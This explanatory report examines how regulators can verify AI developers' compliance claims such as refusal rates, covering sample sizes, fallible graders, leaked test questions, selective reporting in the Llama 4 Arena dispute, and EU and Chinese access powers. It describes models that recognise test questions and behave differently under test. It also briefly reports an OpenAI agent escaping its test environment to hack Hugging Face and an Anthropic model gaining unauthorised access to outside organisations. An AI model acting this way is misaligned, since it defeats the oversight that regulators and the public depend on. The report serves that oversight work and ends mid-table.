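# Verifying AI developers' compliance claims: API testing, weight disclosure, third-party audits and legal liability

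## What a compliance claim says and how it can be false

An AI compliance claim is a developer's statement that its model meets a standard set by someone else, usually a regulator. The claim is often numerical. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of requests for harmful help, and the developer might report that its chatbot refuses 95% of them. Verification means finding out whether the claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses the word in this sense. It distinguishes verification from evaluation, which measures or describes a model whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

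The score in such a claim is the model's compliance level, and the lowest score the regulator accepts is the pass mark. A developer misreports when it claims a higher compliance level than its model has, knowingly or by mistake. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the developer claims 95%, but the model refuses only 93% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 70 instead of the 50 the claim implies, so it fails 40% more often than the regulator believes. The regulator would have rejected the model if the developer had reported the true figure.

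China has such a pass mark. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025. Under its assessment methods, a service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Without the second limit, a model that refused everything would pass. The US federal government relies on self-regulation instead. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes voluntary commitments to independent audits and internal controls. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

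### An auction that needs the true score

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how a regulator might get developers to do better than the pass mark. Developers submit their models by a deadline, and the regulator bars every model below a threshold. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every entrant pays whether it wins or not. The "bid" is the money a developer has spent making its model compliant, which it does not get back if the model fails.

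The scheme uses a score, S(w; x), where w is the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and x is the test data. A higher score is better. If a regulator cares about several measures, S can combine them into a single number. The threshold, ε, is between 0 and 1. Bornstein and colleagues compare it to the American rule that an N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. In the running example, S is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and ε is 0.95.

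The developer computes the score on its own data, and the regulator recomputes it on different data. The first assumption is that both sets of data are independent draws from the same distribution, D. If so, the two results differ only by chance, and there is a single true compliance level, which is the average of S(w; x) over all the test inputs that D could produce. The paper defends this assumption by pointing out that developers and regulators tend to use standard procedures and widely accepted datasets.

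The second assumption is that more compliance costs more money. A strictly increasing function M gives the price of each compliance level, so reaching the threshold costs M(ε). Bornstein and colleagues tested this on models that classify faces by gender. As they raised the minority racial group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, which in practice means paying to collect more data, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. The test covers only one measure on one kind of model, but the assumption seems fairly harmless, since few developers would need a regulator to make them do something that cost nothing.

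Under these two assumptions, a self-interested developer facing a bare threshold spends exactly what it costs to meet the threshold, or stays out if putting the model on the market is worth less than that. With the extra reward, it spends more. In the authors' calculations, the reward raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, but these figures rest on assumed distributions of what a model is worth to its developer, not on the conduct of real companies.

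All of this assumes that the regulator learns the true score. In the equations, a developer's payoff depends on the money it actually spent and, through M, on its model's actual compliance level. No separate variable represents what the developer reports. The written procedure has one line in which the regulator verifies the compliance levels, but it doesn't explain how.

The result that developers exceed the threshold holds only where the regulator can tell true compliance claims from false ones. Suppose, on the paper's 0-to-1 scale for money, that a 95% model costs 0.50 to build, a 93% model costs 0.45, and selling either is worth 0.60. An honest developer with a 95% model gains 0.10. A developer that falsely claims its 93% model complies gains 0.15 if the regulator believes it and loses 0.45 if the regulator finds out. If the regulator believed everybody, a developer would do best to spend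 almost nothing, claim to meet the threshold and keep nearly all of the 0.60. Exaggerating further would also help it win the extra reward.

In an appendix, Bornstein and colleagues leave a realistic protocol for evaluating models to future work and sketch one possible solution. The developer could give the regulator the model's weights or access through an API, which lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Audits and the threat of legal action would keep developers truthful. Elsewhere they cite the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, as a sign that a regulator could grade models today. That seems too optimistic. The Index averages experts' judgments of companies across several areas, and Brundage and colleagues describe the expert scoring as subjective. A regulator could hardly use it to determine whether a model refuses 93% or 95% of harmful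 requests. Maryland Today's *Researchers Develop Market Approach to Greater AI Safety*, published by Bornstein and colleagues' own university, is more cautious and lists methods for evaluating model safety among the things that someone must still develop before the auction can run.

The appendix names the four instruments a regulator has: testing through an API, obtaining or inspecting the weights, relying on auditors, and legal liability for false statements.

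### Behaviour, process and identity

The instrument a regulator needs depends on what the claim is about. The 95% figure is a claim about how the model behaves when given a certain kind of input, so anyone who can query the model can gather evidence on it.

Other claims concern the process a developer followed. The Standardization Administration of China sets many such requirements. A provider must filter all its training data before use, assign different people to label data and to review the labels, and regularly inspect its model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour. The chatbot's answers cannot establish whether any of this happened, so the assessor reads records, such as a random tenth or more of the provider's safety assessments of its data sources. Bornstein and colleagues briefly discuss a similar rule, which would require developers to train with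 differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. They argue that the auction still works because privacy comes in degrees and the regulator can rank the models by it. That may be so, but to rank them the regulator has to know how each developer ran its training, and the models' answers would reveal little about that.

A claim can also concern identity, meaning that the model in use is the one the developer named. The Chinese standard requires providers with a chat interface to give users summary information on the models behind the service. More often the claim is implicit. When a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the regulator will assume that customers are talking to that model. If they are not, even a flawless test of the named model is of little use to the regulator.

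Some statements are too vague to fit this scheme. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They report that outside assessors of the leading companies have so far done little verification, partly because the companies have rarely made claims specific enough to verify. The 95% claim is better because it can turn out to be wrong.

### What the regulator can see

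Researchers classify ways of examining a model by how much access the developer gives. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. With white-box access, an examiner can inspect, run and modify the model's weights and internal computations, which includes fine-tuning the model (training it further) to look for dormant abilities. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The terms black-box and white-box come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term outside-the-box access for what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. Interviews with staff also belong in this category.

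Black-box access is the natural starting point for checking a claim about behaviour, and it is the access a regulator is likely to have, although Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a rigorous audit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who can look deeper only if whoever holds the model cooperates. A process claim calls for outside-the-box access. No type of access is sufficient by itself to verify an identity claim, because the regulator must also establish that the model it examined is the one the public uses.

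Sources define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts a form of it under grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* includes it in white-box access. A rule that promised a regulator "white-box access" without specifying what that includes would leave plenty of room for dispute. Listing what the developer must open would be safer.

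### Five ways to be wrong

The full claim in the running example is that the average of S(w; x) is at least 0.95, where w is the model the public uses now and x covers the harmful requests people actually send. It can be false in at least five ways, several of which don't require intent to deceive.

1. The developer inflates the score. Its own test gives 93%, and it writes 95% in the report to the regulator. API testing could expose this, since a regulator who repeats the test with enough questions will probably get a result near 93%. An auditor with access to the internal test results might find the lower figure in writing, and a written record of that kind is also what a legal case for a false statement would need.

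2. The developer uses favourable test data. Suppose that the model refuses 99% of blatant requests and 87% of disguised ones, and that users send equal numbers of each. The true rate is then 93%. A test in which two thirds of the questions are blatant gives 95%, and every figure in the report is correct. What has failed is the assumption that developer and regulator draw on the same distribution. API testing with questions that the regulator has chosen could expose the difference, as could an auditor who reads the developer's test set. Bornstein and colleagues suggest something close to this for cases where the data differ: the regulator collects its own data and compares them with the developer's, or developers contribute theirs to a common pool.

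3. The model behaves differently under test. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about a black-box test can change the model's answers on the test cases and leave the underlying flaws alone. A developer could also recognise the regulator's account and apply a stricter filter to it. The line between this and honest improvement is not always clear. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, puts its own questions to models, and Euronews (2024), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that one company's model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork and adjustment. The company may have made its model more compliant in general, or only on the sort of question that officials ask; the pass by itself does not settle which. Obtaining the weights could expose special treatment of the regulator, because a regulator who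 runs the model on its own machines takes the developer out of the exchange. A model with a trained habit of recognising test questions would keep that habit there, and the regulator would have to look for it in the model's internal workings.

4. The developer serves a different model. The regulator tests a model that refuses 95%, and customers get a cheaper one that refuses 93%, always or only at busy hours. The motive may have nothing to do with regulation. Brundage and colleagues list, among the practical troubles of outside evaluators, providers that switch to weaker or quantized models when overloaded and tell nobody. (A quantized model stores its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run and can change its answers.) Here too the weights could expose the substitution, because they give the regulator a reference copy whose outputs it can compare with those of the public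 service.

5. The model changes after approval. The claim was true on the day of the test, and then the developer retrained the model or altered the software around it. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the Chinese standard a provider must repeat its in-house safety assessment after every important update, and the assessor checks that a record exists for each one, so a good deal turns on which updates count as important. Auditors who keep their access after approval, and do not leave with the first report, could expose such a change.

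## Turning the claim into a test

A regulator cannot yet test the claim that a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests, because the sentence leaves too much open. A testable version might run like this:

> Version 4.2 of the model, with the system prompt and filters that customers get, refuses at least 95% of harmful requests. The requests are in English and cover an agreed list of topics, and half of them are disguised as something innocent. A response counts as a refusal if two trained graders agree that it gives no usable help. The regulator will send the model 1,200 of these requests and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim.

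Each phrase closes a loophole. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, and filters are separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs. A developer could tighten either for the test without changing the model's weights. The share of disguised requests matters because the model in the running example refuses them less often than blatant ones. The scoring rule determines how to count ambiguous responses, such as one that apologizes and then gives half the recipe.

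*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record a similar list of details: the model version, the company serving the model, the settings, the prompt templates, the scoring method and whether safeguards were on. The guidance is mainly about measuring what models can do and excludes refusal testing, but the list applies there too. It also warns that a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so a model may refuse a question one day and answer it the next although nobody has changed anything.

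### How many questions

Suppose for now that the regulator draws its questions at random from the agreed population and grades every answer correctly. A model with a true compliance level of 95% will rarely score exactly 95%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite pool, so ordinary sampling statistics apply. For a pass/fail score s on n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 questions and a score of 95%, it is 2.2 percentage points, more than the gap between 93% and 95%.

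The regulator can make two mistakes. It can reject a true claim, which is a false alarm, or it can let a 93% model through. Statisticians call the chance of avoiding the second mistake the power of the test, and here it is the detection probability of the audit. If p₀ is the claimed level and p₁ the level the regulator wants to be able to catch, the number of questions needed is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

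where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and z₂ is 1.282 for a power of 90%. Setting p₀ to 0.95 and p₁ to 0.93 gives 1,175, or about 1,200. The rule is then simple: the regulator rejects the claim if the model answers 73 or more of the 1,200 harmful requests. A 95% model would answer 60 on average and a 93% model 84. With only 100 questions and the same false-alarm rate, the regulator would catch the 93% model about one time in four.

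Passing this test doesn't prove that the model reaches 95%. A 94% model passes about half the time, because the rule gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reverses the burden of proof and certifies a model only if the data rule out a failure rate at or above the limit. With 1,200 questions, that means at most 47 failures. A 93% model would almost never pass, but a model at exactly 95% would usually fail too. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate of about 96.7%. The choice of rule is a policy question, but the stricter one seems better for serious harms, since the developer, unlike the public, can build in a margin.

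### Failures too rare to show up

For some requests, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, 95% is a very low bar. A regulator might want a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and a test of ordinary size would then probably show no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent questions produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result supports a rate below p with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%, which requires

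n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 questions for a failure rate below 1% and 29,956 for a rate below 1 in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good approximation. If the model fails once, the numbers rise to 473 and about 47,000.

The test is demanding for developers too. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 requests has only a 5% chance of answering 30,000 questions without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be no higher than about 1 in 285,000. Writing 30,000 realistic and genuinely different requests for help with a weapon may well be harder than running them.

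### Related questions and fallible graders

The questions must be genuinely different because all these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. A regulator short of material might take 120 harmful requests and phrase each in ten ways. If the model treats all ten phrasings alike, the resulting 1,200 questions provide only as much information as 120. Likewise, 300 clean answers to 30 requests phrased ten ways each would support only a failure rate below about 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent questions.

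Miller measured the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. The true standard error was 1.88 times the simple formula's result on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The number of questions needed grows with the square of these factors, so the regulator's 1,200 would become about 4,200 or 11,000. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that putting the same question to the model several times creates the same dependence. The mistake appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The remedy is to count requests rather than phrasings, and to calculate the error from the differences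 between whole groups of related questions.

Grading is the other weak point. People can read 1,200 answers, but 30,000 is another matter, and evaluators often use a second language model as the grader. Feng and colleagues show what its mistakes do to the result. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR the share of proper refusals that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is α, the grader will on average report

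α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

A grader that catches 70% of harmful answers and never flags a proper refusal measures a 7% failure rate as 4.9%, so the 93% model appears to score 95.1%. A grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of proper refusals makes a model that truly scores 95% appear to score 93.6%. Either error is about as large as the misreport the regulator is trying to find.

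The regulator can correct for this by having people grade a sample of the same answers, estimating TPR and FPR from that sample, and solving the equation for α. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this kind of correction and adds confidence intervals that account for the limited number of both test questions and human-graded answers.

With the second grader above, the correction raises the number of questions the regulator needs from 1,200 to about 1,800, even if the regulator knows the grader's error rates exactly. It doesn't know them exactly, and the variance formula in *Noisy but Valid* implies that with fewer than about 600 human-graded answers, no number of machine-graded ones would give 90% power. Since 1,200 human-graded answers would be enough without a machine, the automatic grader saves less than half of the human work. It is more useful where the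 gap is wider. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, Feng and colleagues found that machine-assisted tests did better than purely human ones when the grader was good and could do worse when it was poor.

A regulator can't check the grader once and reuse the result for every developer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing such calibration between models without a specific justification. It adds that even a modest leftover bias can point to the wrong winner in a near-tie, which is what a regulator faces when choosing between 93% and 95%.

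When failures are rare, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of refusals would produce 300 false alarms in 30,000 answers, few enough for people to read. But people would not see the harmful answers the grader missed, so if it catches 90% of harmful answers, the test needs about 33,300 questions instead of 30,000.

### Whose questions

Adding questions to a test reduces chance error but doesn't correct a biased selection of questions. A developer that tested with 12,000 questions, two thirds of them blatant, could report 95%, plus or minus 0.4 points, and still be wrong about the questions its users ask.

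Bornstein and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both sides draw on the same distribution. They defend the assumption by citing shared public datasets, which make the two sets of questions alike but also give the developer access to the questions. A test estimates the true score only if nobody has shaped the model around the particular inputs in the test. A public dataset meets the assumption as stated but can violate this condition.

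The developer sees what its users ask, but the regulator mostly has to guess the distribution of requests. The simplest fix is for the claim to give a separate figure for each kind of request (here 99% for blatant requests and 87% for disguised ones), so that the regulator can apply its own weights. Each figure then needs its own test, and scores further from 100% are noisier. Distinguishing a true 87% from a claimed 89% takes about 2,200 disguised requests.

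### Leaked questions and the best of several tries

Test questions leak into training data by accident because developers collect training text from the web, where public tests are posted. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports a study that found that over half of the samples from key tests were in the training data of Llama 1, an early model from Meta. Suppose the chatbot in the running example has learned to refuse every leaked question and refuses the others at its true rate of 93%. If 29% of the questions have leaked, it will score 95%. A developer can get the same effect on purpose by training on the test or on close imitations of it.

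Even without a leak, a developer can pass a test through selective reporting. Suppose it trains ten variants of its model, all with a true rate of 93%, and may submit each to the regulator's 1,200-question test. Each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The developer can then publish that result and omit the rest. A team can also misreport in good faith, by picking the variant that does best on an in-house test and reporting its score. On a 200-question test, a model with a true rate of 93% scores 95% or better about one time in six, so the chance that at least one of ten such variants does is over 80%.

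Statisticians have standard corrections for multiple tries. The library that *evalci* describes applies them to every comparison an analyst ran, including those the analyst might prefer to leave out. A regulator can apply the same corrections only if it knows how many tries there were.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public scoreboard run by LMArena, shows both problems. Anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

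When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). The downloadable version was different. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the tested model to please human voters, in a statement Willison also quotes. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, in which the tested model tended to write long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

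The advertised score came from a real model, but it was a customized version, not the one people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental" but did not indicate that the result didn't apply to the downloadable one. In a compliance claim, the phrase "version 4.2, with the system prompt and filters that customers get" is meant to prevent a developer from testing one version and releasing another.

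ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test sets. Later accounts support the charge that Meta used special versions. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted to using unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks, and The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit".

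In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million leaderboard votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many variants privately and published only the score they liked. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

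To test how much a developer gains by picking its best-scoring variant, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but they report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

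Singh and colleagues also examined how training on the test affects scores. They varied the amount of Arena data in a model's training and measured its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions whose results closely track the Arena's. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It argued that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It attributed the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary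 noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also argued that a gain on ArenaHard is weak evidence about human votes, since that benchmark has 500 questions and an automatic grader.

LMArena has the stronger argument about size. Its reply about the identical copies misses the point, because a developer that picks the best of several scores is exploiting noise. Its strongest argument is that a lucky variant's score drifts back to its true level as the leaderboard collects new votes. A regulator that approves a model after a single test has no such correction, unless it tests the chosen variant again with new questions.

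### Fresh questions and registered claims

One remedy for leaks is to keep the test questions private. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme that tests models on unpublished data (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply original datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The programme began with three tests and results for one model, and it will take on more as capacity allows. That would be too slow for a regulator that had to judge every model on the market.

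Private questions are also hard to reuse, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question the regulator sends. Singh and colleagues note the same problem on the Arena, where companies that serve their own models can collect all the requests put to them. After one test through a developer's API, the regulator should treat those 1,200 questions as known to that developer. Replacing them costs money, and the new set may be slightly harder or easier than the old one. A two-point difference in difficulty would be as large as the misreport. The regulator can deal with this by writing a much larger pool at the start and drawing each test from it at random, but it then has to write most of the questions before anyone needs them. A developer that fails the test also can't easily challenge the questions, because it isn't allowed to discuss them.

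To counter selective reporting, the regulator can require developers to register a claim before testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar step for evaluators, who should settle their methods and objectives before they collect any data. The developer would file its full compliance claim, including the exact version, and the regulator would draw its questions only after that. Every result would stay on record. Singh and colleagues likewise ask the leaderboard to keep all scores and set a public limit on private variants, for instance three at a time.

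Registration doesn't require a developer to disclose every internal test, which would be a heavy burden for a company that tests new versions constantly. The developer may choose which variant to submit however it likes, because a 93% model will still fail a single official test on fresh questions nine times out of ten, provided the developer doesn't alter the answers during the test. Deciding what to do after a failure is harder. An honest developer should be able to fix its model and try again, but each new attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. To keep that risk at 10% over two attempts, the regulator needs about 1,500 fresh questions for each.

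## What access a regulator can demand

Anyone with a customer account can put 1,200 questions to a chatbot, but a regulator needs legal powers or the developer's consent to test a model before release, read internal test results, examine the weights or keep its questions hidden from the developer. As of December 2026, the European Union has the widest formal powers, China uses its powers the most, and the United States and the United Kingdom depend on consent.

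### Documents first

The EU's AI Act gives it powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The rules set no minimum refusal rate. Providers (the Act's term for companies that put models on the market) must document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. A figure such as a 95% refusal rate would therefore usually reach the AI Office in a developer's own documents, and the Office would be checking whether the model matched what the developer had said.

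The European Commission's formal procedure begins with a request for information under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. The Commission may demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to discuss what information it has. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

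In the running example, the Commission could ask for every in-house refusal test of version 4.2, including the questions and graded answers. If the developer has a 93% result on file but reports only a 95% result, it has supplied misleading information, which is punishable even though the Act requires no particular refusal rate. The request is much less useful against a developer that tested only with favourable questions, because its documents would be accurate.

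### Grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may assess a model's compliance if the answers to an information request are insufficient. It may also investigate EU-level dangers from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

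If a developer sends nothing, or only vague information, the Office clearly has grounds for an evaluation. But a developer that sends a complete file showing 95% appears to have supplied sufficient information. The Office could answer that a figure it cannot check is insufficient, which seems the sensible reading, though a developer might contest it. For a model with systemic risk, the Office can avoid this dispute by relying on the risk as its ground instead. Neither ground obviously suits random audits, in which a regulator tests some developers without suspecting them of anything.

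The developer also knows before testing begins that a test is coming and roughly what it concerns. The Office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about internal tests and safeguards, and it must state the purpose, reasons and deadline in its request for access.

### What the developer must open

The Act itself mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is far more specific. The access may include:

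- APIs
- internal access, a term the regulation leaves undefined
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while interacting with it

The access demanded may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Defining access this way avoids the ambiguity of a label such as "white-box access". The list doesn't mention training data, but it is open-ended, and the Commission could ask about the data under Article 91.

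Different kinds of access would expose different faults in the 95% claim. Through an API, the Commission can repeat the refusal test. Source code might contain a rule that treats the Commission's account differently from a customer's, and the hosting infrastructure could show which model customers actually reach. With an employee's access, the Commission might simply find the 93% result. But it can't demand all of this by default, because the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A plain refusal test might justify only API access, and a demand for the weights would need a further reason, such as a suspicion that the developer was manipulating the answers.

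The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components and conditions, and it may set minimum speeds. Minimum speeds matter because a developer could obstruct a test without refusing it, by limiting how many requests the Commission can send. At 100 requests a day, the 1,200-question test would take 12 days and a 30,000-question test for rare failures would take 300 days. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

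The Commission may also order the provider to disable any logging that could track or record its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, the provider could record the Commission's private test questions when they reach its servers. If the provider complies, the Commission can reuse the questions on a later version or on another provider's model. But an API looks the same from outside whether or not logging is enabled, so the Commission would have to take the provider's word that it is off or inspect the hosting infrastructure.

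### Models and products

The claim in the running example covers the chatbot's system prompt and filters as well as its model. The AI Act treats the finished product as an "AI system", which has separate rules. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged but strengthened the AI Office's powers over such systems. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or group of companies, and those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Office to publish its decisions under the new enforcement articles, including the names of the parties and any penalties.

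The detailed access list in Regulation 2026/1755 applies only to evaluations of models. Access through an API or the hosting infrastructure would normally let the Commission also observe the filters in operation, but a developer could argue that a model evaluation doesn't cover the components added to the model. If the Commission wants to check what customers get, it should name the system prompt and filters among the components it requests.

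### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, and whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also consider any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep the provider's secrets. The Commission must assess their information security before appointing them.

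The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, use the EU's procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A provider may object to an expert, giving reasons. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high bar makes it hard for a provider to delay a test by disputing who conducts it.

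Under the rule on contracts, the Commission weighs a candidate's contracts with developers, but they don't automatically exclude anyone. A strict ban would be awkward because many of the people with experience testing the most advanced models got it by working with the developers. A lenient reading would let a developer's recent contractor check that developer's claims. The Commission has kept the discretion to decide case by case, so its first appointments will matter more than the rule's wording.

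### What the Commission has done so far

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. In May, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said that once the Commission's powers began, it would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed.

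The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Cybersecurity, safety and copyright were among the subjects (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, contrasts the requests with the very cooperative supervision that came before (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

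OpenAI and Anthropic have faced closer questioning. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel later added its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every time a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result.

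By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its work on evaluations would cover. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society organisations urge the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They add that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

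The AI Office's capacity may limit its access more than the law does. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The office is looking for outside help. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which external evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop will discuss whether evaluators should also see training data, internal deployment logs and models that the company uses only in-house.

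Timing is also an open issue because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. The exemption matters less for claims about a chatbot already on sale, but it would matter a good deal if the EU wanted developers to prove their refusal rates before launch.

### China's filing procedure

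Chinese regulators check generative AI services before launch and don't need grounds for suspicion. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, not to research or in-house tools. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a safety assessment and file with the authorities. Officials interpret this condition broadly, so it covers most public chatbots.

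The provider starts by testing itself, and the national standard described earlier, GB/T 45654-2025, is the yardstick. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but a company that wants to complete a filing has little reason to ignore it. Its separate sets of questions, which the model should refuse or should answer, go back to a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003. Under that document a provider needed three question banks:

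| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
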